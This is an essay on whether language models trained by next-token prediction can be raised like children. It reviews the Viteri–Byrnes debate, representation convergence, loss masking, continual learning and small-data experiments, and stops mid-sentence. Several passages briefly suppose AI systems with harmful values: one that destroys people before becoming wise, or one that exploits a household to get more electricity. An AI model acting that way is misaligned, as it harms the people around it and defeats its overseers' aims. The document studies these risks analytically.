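# Can a language model trained by next-token prediction be given a human-like childhood?

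## The proposal and what would count as a human-like childhood

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, acquire most of their abilities by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous body of human writing. AI researchers have repeatedly proposed raising a machine roughly as parents raise a child, in the hope that it will come to share human values. Whether this can be done with a system that learns only by prediction depends a good deal on what counts as a childhood.

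The hope of giving a model a human-like childhood comes from the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. Nobody has written human values down as a list of rules, yet most children learn them without one. If a good upbringing tends to make good people, perhaps it could make good AIs. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, add that humans are the only known examples of aligned organisms with general intelligence. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, in the *Presidential Column* of the Association for Psychological Science (APS), also looks to caregivers, because parents, teachers and therapists have to help other people form their own goals without simply dictating them.

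The idea goes back at least to Alan Turing (1950), who proposed programming something like a child's mind and then educating it, instead of programming an adult mind directly. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that so little mechanism would be easy to program.

A recent version of the proposal, from Aydin and colleagues, would keep next-token prediction but change the training text. An existing model would rewrite every document as the experience of a single "I", who opens *Moby Dick*, hears about forestry from a kind grandfather, and works up from simple definitions of honesty to hard ethical dilemmas. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, trace this plan back to Turing and want to add explicit ethical rules that a computer can check, such as protecting life and telling the truth, with an order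 of priority for when they conflict.

### How a language model learns

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that did come next in a recorded text and computes a number, the loss:

loss = sum over all positions of −log p(next token given the earlier ones)

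Suppose a model is trained on the text "I am hungry", with each word counted as one token. It gives "I" a probability of 0.05 as the first word, "am" 0.1 after "I", and "hungry" 0.02 after "I am". The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 3.00, 2.30 and 3.91. The loss is their sum, 9.21, and it would be the same whether or not anyone was hungry. A learning algorithm called gradient descent then slightly adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, in the direction that lowers the loss. If the probability of "hungry" rises to 0.2, its term falls to 1.61 and the loss falls to 6.91.

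Pretraining comes first and is this exercise on a huge scale. It produces what Aydin and colleagues describe as an extremely powerful auto-complete tool. Post-training then turns this tool into something that holds a conversation, reinforcing the behaviour its developers want and suppressing the rest. By the time post-training starts, according to Aydin and colleagues, the model has already absorbed most of its patterns of reasoning, along with whatever values were in the raw text.

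Post-training often uses reinforcement learning, which works from a score instead of a recorded answer. An agent observes something and chooses an action by a rule called its policy. A reward function assigns numbers to the situations that follow, and training makes the actions that led to high numbers more likely. Turing described much the same process in terms of reward and punishment signals, and reported that he had taught one such machine a few things, though by methods too unorthodox to count as a real success. He also noted that if a teacher can communicate only by rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. A predictor receives far more information because every token in the record comes with its correct answer, but all of those answers concern what somebody else wrote.

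Reinforcement learning requires a definition of what counts as good. A programmer usually writes it for a machine, and evolution has already provided it for animals in the form of innate drives.

### Viteri's argument for nurture

Scott Viteri makes the most direct argument that upbringing could matter more than underlying machinery in *Nature < Nurture for AIs* (2023), a post addressed to other alignment researchers. He asks them to imagine an AI whose training resembles a human childhood "in all of the relevant ways", perhaps with a loving mother, peers to play with and a wider society to join. He expects most of them to predict an alien mind, but he argues the opposite. He uses "nurture" to mean the training data and training procedure, and "nature" to mean transistors, gradient descent and transformers, the network design that nearly all current language models share.

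1. Few designs for a mind work well, so capable minds converge on the same design and the same concepts.
2. Values are themselves built out of concepts, so whatever selects the concepts also selects the values.
3. Hence, for a sufficiently capable AI, training data and training procedure matter more than architecture.

The job of alignment researchers, he concludes, is to be "good parents".

Viteri mentioned as evidence for convergence that the most competent AIs share almost the same architecture, and that accurate image classifiers tend to develop the same internal parts, such as curve detectors. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, gave a counterexample in the comments under Viteri's post. A child's brain is a very competent learner, and nobody trained it on the internet, so at least two quite different designs work. Viteri granted that several designs will reach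 any fixed level of competence, but he expected competition to eliminate the differences in the limit. He thought that if designs have not converged yet, it is because people are not yet smart enough to find the best ones.

Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. It holds that as models grow more capable, their internal representations (the lists of numbers that stand for each picture or sentence) come to resemble one another. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that much of the evidence was an artefact of model size. Wider networks score as more similar on some measures even when they have nothing in common, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing between two models' items many times and counted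 only the similarity above what shuffling produced. Similarity in the overall shape of the representations then largely stopped growing with scale, but agreement about neighbours remained. If one model places a picture closest to certain others, another model tends to place the matching captions close together too.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) extends the surviving claim beyond close neighbours. The paper links all the items in each model's representation by the shortest possible network of connections, then compares which items are directly joined in the two networks. That agreement also held up after correction and generally grew with capability. Agreement on exact distances was much weaker.

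This is decent support for a modest version of Viteri's first step. Capable models come to agree on which things go together. But all of them learned from pictures and text that humans made or collected, and none had the sort of history that would show what a really different mind converges on. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) also found, in experiments on dozens of pretrained models and thousands of smaller training runs, that a shared world alone does not determine which kinds of agreement appear reliably from run to run, because this depends on the training procedure and the objective.

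The step from concepts to values is weaker. Many alignment researchers accept the orthogonality thesis, on which almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Two agents may have exactly the same concept of pain, yet one may try to relieve it while the other tries to cause it. Viteri anticipates this objection. He argues that an AI that maximises paperclips needs a concept of a paperclip, and that its goal is then a kind of pointer to one of its concepts. He doubts that selection would shape the concepts but leave the pointer random. He imagines a civilisation of octopuses that invents the transformer. To get that far, they would have needed computers, chip factories, global supply chains and some way of setting prices, so they would have had to cooperate on an enormous scale. He expects that they would have reasonably human values by then.

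The octopus story shows at most that a successful civilisation must cooperate internally, not that it would have human values. Viteri concedes this in an appendix, noting that one can imagine a civilisation of paperclip-makers that coordinates superbly. He says he has an argument that cooperation and human values are deeply related, but leaves it for another post.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) found that more capable language models have more similar values. It asked many models to choose between pairs of outcomes and used their choices to estimate how much each model valued each outcome. The paper suggests that this similarity may be due to pretraining on overlapping data, in which case it reflects what the models read rather than which values work. Some of the values were also not ones a parent would hope for. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about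 ten American lives. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found that models also differed in their priorities when facing dilemmas that developers' written guidelines often didn't clearly resolve. Claude models leaned towards ethical responsibility, OpenAI's models towards efficiency, and Gemini and Grok towards emotional depth. On some values, one model scored 4.5 times as often as another. All of these models were highly competent by 2025 standards, so competence had not determined their priorities.

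Both results count against the idea that function selects values, but they lend some support to Viteri's conclusion. If models resemble each other because they were trained on the same text, and differ because their developers used different training procedures, then data and procedure matter a great deal, and Viteri may well be right about language models for a reason he did not rely on.

The conclusion is also odd, because if good values come with competence whatever a mind's origins, upbringing should matter as little as architecture does. Viteri raises a version of this worry when he asks why he bothers with alignment at all. He answers that computers are so fast that an AI could destroy people long before it has had to be wise in order to survive, so upbringing has to supply good values in the meantime. He bases the claim that architecture matters little on the "bitter lesson", the observation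 that methods that learn from more computation keep beating methods that rely on knowledge people have built in. He also points out that the best way to predict what a language model will output about ancient Rome is to read about ancient Rome, not to study the network.

That is a good point about facts, but it may not apply to how a learner responds to a kind word. *Can't we just train it to act like a human*, from the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI risk, *If Anyone Builds It*, argues that people's reactions to their upbringing depend on how human brains work, so a system with a different architecture and origin would not react to a kindergarten as children do. Its main example is the Soviet attempt to produce a perfectly selfless New Soviet Man, which failed because people were less malleable than the planners supposed. The example seems to me to show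 more about people than about machines, because the planners ran into drives that people already had. A new network with random weights has no such drives, so it may be easier to shape than any child. Still, the lessons that shape it may not be the ones that work on children, which is a problem for anyone who wants to train a model by copying good parenting.

Byrnes had asked about an AI with an exact copy of a sociopath's brain and a loving family, and near the end of the exchange Viteri agreed that it could grow into a sociopathic adult. He then restated his thesis as the claim that there is some level of competence α such that nurture matters more than nature for every agent at or above α. He added that "matters more than" still needed a precise meaning. The original version had already said "sufficiently capable", so this is partly a clarification. But no existing agent could refute the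 restated claim, because α might lie above all of them. The claim also fits poorly with his worry about timing, because the AIs most in need of good parents are those that become powerful before they become wise, and they may well fall below α.

### Testing the definition

So far the word "childhood" has gone undefined, and most of Byrnes's objections aim at exactly that. His method is to propose cases.

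Byrnes suggests that a rock raised in a loving human family would just sit there, even if the family talked to it and tucked it in at night for eighteen years. Viteri answered that he was talking about an AI and not a rock. That is fair, but the example still shows that a childhood cannot consist only of what the surroundings offer, because something in the learner has to take it in.

Byrnes's next candidate, AlphaZero, is certainly an AI. It is the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Byrnes imagines adding a small wrapper that makes it wander at random through the house until it finds a chessboard, then spend ten years playing itself around the clock. The house and parents are the same as the child's. At the end, the program has excellent intuitions about chess positions and no human values. This case is more damaging than the rock because the program learns very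 well, but learns nothing from the family.

Viteri replied that a chess program fits our intuitive notion of an AI less well than GPT-4 does. He compared AI to life, which can sustain itself in many environments, whereas AlphaZero would be "squashed" in most of them. Byrnes thought this was circular, because an intuitive notion of AI that excludes the chess program probably already includes human-like qualities. I think Byrnes has the stronger argument. General adaptability would exclude AlphaZero, but it would not guarantee any interest in people. An adaptable system might, for example, study the household closely to get more electricity.

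A model trained to predict recordings of children from a very large number of homes might, unlike the chess program, behave a lot like a child. Byrnes calls this "not a crazy hypothesis" but considers it a different topic, and Viteri agrees that imitation is not what he has in mind. But the model's behaviour would have a different cause from a child's. A child says "I'm hungry" because she is hungry, whereas the model produces the sentence in situations where children in the recordings tended to say it, for the reason shown in the worked example above. The If Anyone Builds It website makes the same point about adults, that an AI does not become drunk by imitating a drunk person. Children also don't need such recordings. Byrnes notes that a person can grow into a normal adult without ever meeting another child.

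Finally, suppose someone understood the brain well enough to build a working copy of a child's brain, running the same algorithms for the same reasons, and put it in a human-like body with a loving family. Byrnes calls this the most central example possible of an AI with a human-like childhood. Viteri accepted the example and wished him "the best of luck getting it done in time".

These cases suggest a working definition. A learner has a human-like childhood if it lives among people who respond to what it does, acts from motives like a child's, and learns in a way that turns those exchanges into lasting changes like the ones they make in a child. Legs and eyes aren't part of the definition. Turing had already set them aside, citing Helen Keller, whose education succeeded because she and her teacher could communicate in both directions. But requiring motives again raises the question of who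 supplies them.

### Byrnes's dilemma

Byrnes describes a human child as an active agent who decides what to say, what to think about and where to go. Children mostly play with other children, for example, because they want to and not because anyone makes them. He argues that a human-like childhood therefore requires the AI to do certain things and not others. Which things these are is not self-evident, so the programmer has to build them in, at least to some extent. If the programmer does, there is a lot of nature in the AI, and nurture is not the main influence on how it turns out. Otherwise, Byrnes sees no reason to believe that the AI will have a human-like childhood at all.

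The argument has three steps. A childhood requires child-like action, child-like action requires somebody to build in its source, and if the source is built in, much of the result comes from nature rather than nurture. Few people would dispute the first step. The other two can be challenged, and Viteri mostly challenges the last.

Viteri concedes that the programmer has to put something in, since someone had to think of gradient descent, but he thinks the shaping can be light. The programmer sets up the "outer loop" through which the AI interacts with its environment, for instance by arranging its text into observations, an internal state and actions, and the AI's experience supplies the content. Viteri contrasts this with hard-coding right and wrong, and he counts Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model against written principles, as an example of that. He would presumably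 consider Drechsler and Plump's ranked rules worse.

This is again Turing's reasonable hope about the notebook. Turing was more explicit about the child machine's innate structure, though. He identified it with hereditary material, and expected experimenters to try one child machine after another until they found one that learned well. His scheme therefore requires someone to work on the innate structure, even if there turns out to be little of it.

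Even light shaping can have a large effect, since a reward function can be a single line of code and still determine nearly everything an agent does. If one line in the chess program were changed so that it scored a position by the number of pieces left on the board, ten years of play would produce a very different player. If the outer loop contains a line like that, the child-like motives come from that line.

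Byrnes asked for an example of a design that makes an AI behave like a child in non-trivial ways, without imitating other children or being laboriously programmed to do so. Viteri suggested a group of language models that send one another messages while they continue to learn from internet text. He expected honest and efficient communicators to do best, since the others would stop talking to a dishonest one. Byrnes replied that such models get their human-like behaviour by imitating human text. The example therefore does not meet his conditions, though it may describe a useful training method.

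Some of the disagreement is about where to draw the line between nature and nurture in a machine. *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations*, a review of De Kai's book *Raising AI*, compares research scientists to evolution, because they determine what kinds of minds are possible, and training engineers to early parents, because they shape foundational values. The comparison is helpful, but it doesn't fit the reward function well. Engineers choose the reward function during training, which resembles parenting, but in humans, genes rather than parents determine what a baby finds rewarding.

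Viteri counts the training procedure as nurture, which would normally include the loss or reward. If so, his thesis is fairly easy to defend, because almost everything that distinguishes one trained network from another is nurture. But "nurture" then covers much that human parents never do, so the record of good human parents is no longer evidence that nurturing a model will go well.

Something that belongs to a child's nature could also reach a model as training data. Luo, Li and Deng (2025), in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child*, argue that language models lack the core knowledge that humans have, the basic cognitive structures on which later skills rest. They do not attribute this lack to the architecture, and they propose supplying the missing structures through large amounts of synthetic training data. If this worked, it would be a success for training, but a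 designer would still be deciding in advance what the child should bring to its upbringing, so it would not resolve Viteri's dilemma.

### Three readings of "childhood"

Much of the exchange goes in circles because "a human-like childhood" can mean at least three things.

A human-like childhood can mean the same experience, where the learner receives the input a child does, including responses to its own actions. It can mean the same learning process, where the learner changes for the reasons a child does, with similar drives and a similar way of learning from what happens. Or it can mean the same resulting character, an adult with recognisably human values, whatever produced them. The test cases differ in which of these senses they satisfy.

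| Case | Same experience | Same learning process | Same resulting character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock in a loving family | Surroundings only | No | No |
| Chess program that wanders the house | Surroundings only | No | No |
| Model that imitates recordings of children | Second-hand | No | Perhaps, in outward behaviour |
| Copy of a child's brain in a human-like body | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the range of human characters |

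The last cell covers a wide range, including some results that no one hopes for from an upbringing, such as the sociopath's brain.

People who want to raise an AI as a child ultimately care about its character. Aydin and colleagues want to shape character through a written version of experience, without changing the learning process. They explicitly do not call for interactive training from the first token. The model would predict scripted conversations between "I" and a grandfather, but would get no reply to anything it said. Viteri wants real exchanges, and expects the right experience to produce the right character in a capable enough learner. Byrnes thinks that experience shapes a child's character only through the drives and learning rules already in the child's brain, and that a next-token predictor does not have them.

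## How an environment differs from training data

Early in the exchange, Byrnes objected that an environment is not yet training data. A learning algorithm cannot use a loving mother directly, because someone first has to decide how to turn what happens around her into losses or rewards.

### Two definitions

An environment is whatever answers a learner's actions with new observations. At each step t the learner receives an observation oₜ and takes an action aₜ. The environment is the rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation, given the whole history:

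P(oₜ₊₁ | o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ, aₜ)

Training data is a fixed set of recorded sequences and a rule that turns them into a loss. For next-token prediction, the rule adds up the negative log probabilities of the tokens, as in the "I am hungry" example.

One simple way to tell an environment from training data is to check whether changing the learner's output can change its next input. Suppose a toddler pushes a cup off the table and her father picks it up. If she had thrown the cup at the cat or asked for more milk, something else would have happened. A video of the scene shows only what did happen. A model training on the video may give the father's bending down a probability of 0.9 or 0.001, but the video shows him bending down either way.

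Viteri replied to Byrnes that predicting tokens is "an action like any other". *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, a commentary on a conversation with the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton, similarly describes imitation as reinforcement learning with very short episodes, in which the model guesses one token and is rewarded for how well it guessed. The mathematics allows this, but the guess affects only the score, because the training text continues the same way whatever the model guesses. The commentary accepts that language models are not specifically trained to model how their actions affect the world, but argues that this matters less than Sutton thinks, because a good model of people gives later learning from consequences a head start.

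A conversation with a chatbot can be both an environment and training data. During the conversation, the user's next message depends on what the chatbot has just written, so the user is part of the chatbot's environment. If the developer then trains a new model on the saved conversation, the same text becomes training data, and the new model's outputs won't change it.

A programmer has to decide what the learner should care about, because neither the household nor a recording of it determines this. If the mother frowns at some spilt milk, for example, the programmer could treat the frown as an image to predict, as a penalty, or even as a reward, since some children enjoy the attention. These choices would produce very different learners, even with the same kitchen and parents.

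### The household camera

Viteri suggested using next-token prediction as the loss and thought a body was probably irrelevant. Byrnes applied both ideas literally. He imagined a video camera in the family home in place of the child, and a model learning to predict what the camera would record next. Eventually, when the loving mother says "How are…" and presses a button on the machine, it finishes her sentence with "…you doing, my sweet child?"

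The model has done what its training rewards. In the recordings, the mother usually finished her question after saying "How are". An answer such as "Fine, Mummy" never came at that point, so a model that gave it a high probability would have had a higher loss.

She might do better to finish her question before pressing the button, since the output would then depend on what usually followed the question in the recordings. If she lived alone with the camera, the most likely continuation is silence, or her next remark about dinner. Parents of small babies often pause and then react as though the baby had answered, and the model would learn to predict that pause. If the camera also recorded an older brother, the model might output a convincing imitation of his reply.

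Byrnes pointed out that a child who has met only her mother will still learn to hold a normal conversation. The child has never watched two other people talk, but she has taken part in conversations herself. Recordings made with a camera in the child's place would contain only the mother's side of the conversation.

To fix this, Viteri proposed dividing the model's text into labelled parts. The mother's words would appear under "Observation", and the model would write its thoughts under "State" and its reply under "Action". Training would then update its weights to predict the next observation. This is an improvement because the model has its own place to speak, so it doesn't have to finish her sentences, and what she says next can depend on what it said. By the test above, she is now part of an environment. But the loss is still computed only on her words. The model learns how she reacts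 to its replies, but the loss doesn't measure which replies are better. Viteri expected the model to drift towards actions that made her easier to predict, though Byrnes doubted this.

### Would the model ignore its own hunger?

Byrnes drew a stronger conclusion from the camera. He argued that a model trained this way will never say "I'm hungry" when it is hungry itself. If engineers gave the model an internal "I am hungry" signal, it would soon learn to ignore the signal, which doesn't help predict the video.

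Information theory gives an exact measure of how much a signal can help. Call the signal H, everything else the model has observed X, and the next token Y. The largest possible fall in average loss from adding the signal is the conditional mutual information:

I(Y; H | X) = lowest average loss without H − lowest average loss with H

This is zero when H carries no information about Y beyond what X already provides.

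The machine's "hunger" could be a low battery. If the camera records two parents who never look at the battery and who talk about food just as often whether it is full or empty, Byrnes is right. The battery level doesn't help the model predict the recording, so training won't teach the model to use it.

But his conclusion depends on nobody reacting to the battery. If the mother sees a red light and says "You need charging", the battery signal helps predict her words, and the model will learn to use it. When the battery is low, the model will output "You need charging", repeating her statement about the machine instead of making one about itself.

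The argument fails more clearly if the recording includes a child and the signal comes from a sensor that detects her hunger. For example, she might be hungry in a fifth of the recorded moments, and say "I'm hungry" in half of those but in only 1% of the others. Without the sensor, a model can do no better than give the sentence a probability of 0.108 every time, for an average loss of 0.34. With the sensor, it can give a probability of 0.5 when she is hungry and 0.01 when she isn't, which lowers the average loss to 0.18. Training will therefore make the model rely heavily on the signal.

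Real conversations show the same effect. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained language models to predict what human users type to a chatbot, with or without a short description of what the user wanted. On conversations from a source outside the training set, the description cut their best model's perplexity from 14.92 to 7.42. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the model's uncertainty fell from that of a choice among about 15 equally likely tokens to that of a choice among about 7. This somewhat overstates the benefit, because GPT-4o wrote the descriptions after reading the whole conversation, including the messages the model had to predict. A hunger sensor would not have information from future messages. Still, information about a speaker's aims clearly helps predict what the speaker will say.

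So a predictor can learn to use a hunger signal, but only to predict when this particular child reports hunger. If engineers then connected that input to the machine's battery gauge instead of the hunger sensor, the model would output "I'm hungry" when the battery was low. That sentence would be accurate in the way a fuel warning light is, so Byrnes's "never" was too strong.

However, this accuracy comes from the wiring. If the engineers connected the input to a stranger's stomach instead, the model would output "I'm hungry" whenever that stomach was empty, even if its own battery was full. If the recorded child also claimed to be hungry whenever she wanted a biscuit, the model would copy that too. If nobody ever brought a charger, the frozen model would keep producing the sentence at the same rate, whereas a child whose parents ignored her would soon try screaming or looking in the cupboard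 for food. The child says she is hungry partly because it gets her fed, and food is rewarding to a hungry body.

### Which tokens carry loss

A transcript of family life contains several people's words, and a programmer can choose which of them the model has to predict. The usual method multiplies each token's loss by a number mₜ that is either 1 or 0:

loss = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

A token with mₜ = 0 still helps the model predict later tokens, but the model receives no correction for failing to predict it. In pretraining, mₜ is generally 1 for every token. Developers who fine-tune a chatbot on example conversations usually set it to 1 only for tokens in the chatbot's turns.

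Naous and colleagues did the reverse, putting the loss on the people's turns in 384,336 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. They started from a base model, which has had pretraining but no post-training. The trained model behaved like a user, revealing its request bit by bit and ending conversations at more natural points than chatbots told to play the user did. Its opening messages were also about as varied as real people's, with 94.55% distinct words on the paper's measure, compared with 94.01% for real users and 74.42% for GPT-4o playing a user. Base models made better starting points than models already trained as assistants, and the researchers concluded that a base model is neutral and can take either role. The same transcripts can thus train a model to ask for help or to give it, depending on which turns the programmer applies the loss to.

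| Tokens that carry loss | What the model learns | Likely result in the household |
|---|---|---|
| Other people's turns | How people speak and react | It anticipates the mother's next remark |
| The learner's turns, as a demonstrator wrote them | To reply as the demonstrator did | It answers as the demonstrator's idea of a child |
| Everybody's turns | To continue any speaker | It plays whoever is likely to speak next |

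In an actual upbringing there would be no demonstrator, because the learner would produce its own turns. The ordinary loss is no help here. If a model samples a reply x from its own probabilities p(x) and then trains on that reply, the average push on its weights is zero:

Σ p(x) ∇log p(x) = ∇Σ p(x) = ∇1 = 0

Here ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction to move the weights in to increase a quantity. When a model trains on its own replies, common replies change the weights often but slightly, and rare ones change them seldom but by a lot, so the changes cancel out on average. The model drifts at random without getting better or worse at anything in particular. To steer the model, the programmer can multiply each change by a score from a reward function, which rates some replies higher than others. This is the simplest form of reinforcement learning on a policy. It also illustrates Byrnes's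 dilemma, because prediction can teach the model about its family, but to learn what to say itself, the model needs either someone else's lines to copy or a standard for judging its own.

More elaborate imitation doesn't remove this need. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes simulated users that write out hidden reasoning before they speak, which makes their personalities and goals more consistent. A hidden state that steers speech is closer to what hunger does in a child, but it is still part of an imitation if its purpose is to make the simulated person more realistic.

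### Learning from one stream

Even with a good choice of loss, the order and timing of the data still differ. A child learns continuously from a single stream of experience, which arrives in order, mostly without repeats, and changes little from one moment to the next. Pretraining shuffles its documents so that each batch mixes recipes, court rulings and computer code, and it may go through some of them more than once. Shuffling matters because gradient descent relies on each batch being a rough sample of everything the model has to learn, and ten minutes in a kitchen would cover very little of that.

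Researchers have tested what happens without shuffling, mostly on video. In *Learning from One Continuous Video Stream*, Carreira, King and colleagues (2023) trained models on 24 hours of video in its original order, one short clip at a time. Successive gradients pointed in very similar directions, and Adam, a standard training method, worked badly, partly because it uses momentum, which carries some of each update over into the next. Changing the weights less often, such as once every 2.5 seconds of video, made the models better on unseen video but worse at adapting to the current scene. With suitable settings, a model learning in order did as well on unseen video as a standard model trained on the same material shuffled, but it had first been pretrained on other video in shuffled order, so it did not learn from scratch.

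Training on a continuous stream can severely damage a model if the method isn't adapted. In *Learning from Streaming Video with Orthogonal Gradients*, Han, Gokay and colleagues (2025) further trained a good image model on a 110-minute video of a walk through Venice. Its accuracy at recognising objects, judged by comparison with similar labelled pictures, fell from 74.4% to 1.8%. The researchers then removed the part of each gradient that pointed the same way as recent gradients, leaving only what was new. With this change, accuracy fell only to 51.8%.

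Martinović, Knobel and Asano (2026), in *I Have a Stream*, started from random weights and came closer to closing the gap. Their model learned by filling in hidden patches of video frames. They found that the main problem was near-identical frames within a batch, and that similarity between consecutive batches did little harm. To make the frames in a batch less alike, they varied the colours, favoured parts of the picture where something was moving, and skipped three quarters of the frames. After learning from a 12-hour walk through London in order, and then some ordinary training on labelled pictures, the model classified 77.5% of test pictures correctly. A standard model that saw the same video shuffled reached 77.0%. A network with no video training reached 71.9%, so learning from the ordered video added only 5.6 percentage points. In a larger version, 50 hours of mostly new video worked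 better than four passes through the same 12 hours.

The order of experience therefore looks like an engineering problem, at least for vision. The method still falls short of a child's situation because it draws each batch from a window of about nine minutes of stored video. More importantly, the person carrying the camera decided where to walk and what to look at. Changing the learner's output would not have changed the video, so even a continuous stream of this kind is training data.

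### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

A child who learns to ride a bicycle doesn't lose the ability to talk. Neural networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones, because they store different skills in the same weights, and a change that helps with one can ruin another. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) traces the finding to experiments in 1989.

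Loss of plasticity is a separate problem, in which a network gradually becomes worse at learning anything new. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated it in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. They paired up its 1,000 categories to make a long series of tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. They trained the network on each pair, tested it on new pictures of that pair, and moved on to the next. The tasks did not get harder on average, and the network never had to remember an old one, so its scores could fall only if it was learning less well.

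The network got up to 88% right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task it was doing about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, one of the simplest models available. The same decline appeared across many network designs and settings. In another experiment, a simulated ant learned to walk by reinforcement learning. Its performance improved for about 3 million training steps and then collapsed, although its surroundings had not changed. Many of the units in the ant's network had become inactive, and the rest had become less diverse.

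Dohare and colleagues largely prevented the decline by resetting a tiny fraction of little-used units to random values at each step, a method they call continual backpropagation. Penalising large weights also helped. They did not test large language models, which would have cost too much, so the size of the problem in those models is less certain.

Sutton, one of the paper's authors, has since co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The 2024 experiments do not establish this. In the ImageNet series, the researchers never retested old pairs. In a third experiment, which added new picture categories a few at a time, they kept training on the old categories so that forgetting would not confuse the results.

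### Language models in 2026

Most language models still do not update their weights based on what their users tell them. Hernández-Lobato (2026) notes in *Infinite-Parameter LLMs* that the facts and corrections a user supplies go into the prompt, and the model loses them once the request ends. He proposes a second network that would turn this information into temporary changes to the model's weights, and outlines how to test it.

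Training a model further in stages brings back the problem of forgetting. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which successive rounds of fine-tuning damaged models' knowledge, reasoning, reading comprehension and safety training. Some of the apparent loss is recoverable, because the model still has the knowledge but has stopped applying it properly. Reinforcement learning tends to cause less forgetting than training on other people's text, possibly because it trains the model on its own outputs and so changes it less.

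The most dependable remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes old examples into new training. In *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026), replay almost eliminated forgetting in a small language model, though it required storing the examples. *CLaaS* (2026) combines replay with feedback on what a model does in use, which is closer to an upbringing. Training a model on everything it observes would be simpler, but according to *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, researchers report that the most naive version works poorly.

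Many developers avoid the problem by leaving the weights alone and letting the model keep notes. *Continual Learning Exam* describes both approaches with one formula. A learner has weights θ and an outside store s of memories and written skills, and an experience e changes one or both:

(θ, s) → (θ′, s′), depending on e

When the weights are frozen, only s changes. The exam gave agents of this type 120 series of professional tasks, each with five levels that build on one another. The best system, Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of the series, even though it received feedback and a second attempt after each failure.

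That score mixes learning with ability the model already had. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by running each system twice, once with its experience from earlier problems and once starting afresh on every problem. The best result came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history kept in the prompt, which achieved 25.4% of the improvement still possible for it. Keeping the whole history worked better than purpose-built memory systems. A common failure was forming a wrong belief early and keeping it despite feedback. The tested models are now several versions old, but the comparison of methods is still informative.

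Notes can last, and a system that keeps them changes with experience, but it is doubtful that this meets the requirement that exchanges with people leave lasting changes like those in a child. A child who has been comforted many times reacts differently the next time she is upset, without looking up a record of the comfort. A model can read in its notes that somebody is trustworthy, but its dispositions are the same as on the first day. Changing those usually means changing the weights, and researchers have begun to let models do this themselves. In one experiment in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model has to repair a damaged copy of itself.

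## Experiments that train models on a child's share of experience

Even if engineers solved forgetting and could train a model on one unbroken stream of experience, a child's stream would contain far less language than current models are trained on. Several research groups have tested how much a model can learn by prediction from so little. Some use transcripts of family life, some add pictures or video, and some let a small model talk to a larger one that plays the teacher or parent. Most of these researchers wanted to understand how people learn language or how to train models cheaply, not to raise an AI, so their results are only partly relevant to an artificial childhood.

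### The data gap

Feng, Tan and Frank estimate in *Baby Scale* (2026) that children receive between 10 million and 100 million words during early development, while large language models often train on 1 trillion to 10 trillion. Wilcox, Hu and colleagues estimate in *Bigger is not always better* (2025) that an American child receives under 100 million words by the start of adolescence. Meta's Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion tokens. A child who heard 100 million words every 13 years would need almost two million years to hear 15 trillion words.

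The comparison is a little unfair to the model, because Llama 3's training text covered dozens of languages and 17% of it was computer code. A word count also leaves out the child's other input, such as what she sees and touches. A more useful question is how much text a model needs to match children at something they can all do, usually grammar. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026), several studies indicate that children process syntax much as adults do by age five, after hearing about 50 million words.

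### Speech from twenty homes

BabyView is a collection of about 1,500 hours of video from cameras that young children wore at home. Feng and colleagues selected 20 of its English-speaking families, with children aged 6 to 36 months, and trained models on automatic transcripts of what people said. The largest family supplied about 725,000 tokens and the smallest about 1,000. All 20 together supplied 2.8 million, less than a third of even the low estimate of what one child hears.

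The researchers trained a separate model on each family's data and one on all the families' data combined. To vary the number of families without varying the amount of text, they also made four mixtures of about 725,000 tokens each, drawn from 2, 5, 10 or 20 families. One model design was GPT-2, an ordinary next-token predictor that OpenAI released in 2019. The other was GPT-BERT, which learns partly by next-token prediction and partly by filling in blanks using the words on both sides. They trained each design in two sizes and repeated every run five times from different random starting weights.

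To test grammar, the researchers gave the models pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The lie on the foot is flat" and "The lies on the foot is flat". A model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence, so guessing scores 50%. A second test measured whether the similarity between words in a model correlates with people's similarity judgments. A third checked whether a model applies what is true of a general category to a made-up member of it, and a fourth checked whether it assigns a higher probability to the more plausible continuation of an everyday scenario. They removed every test item containing a word that never occurred in the recordings.

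GPT-2 in its larger size, with 124 million weights, got these results:

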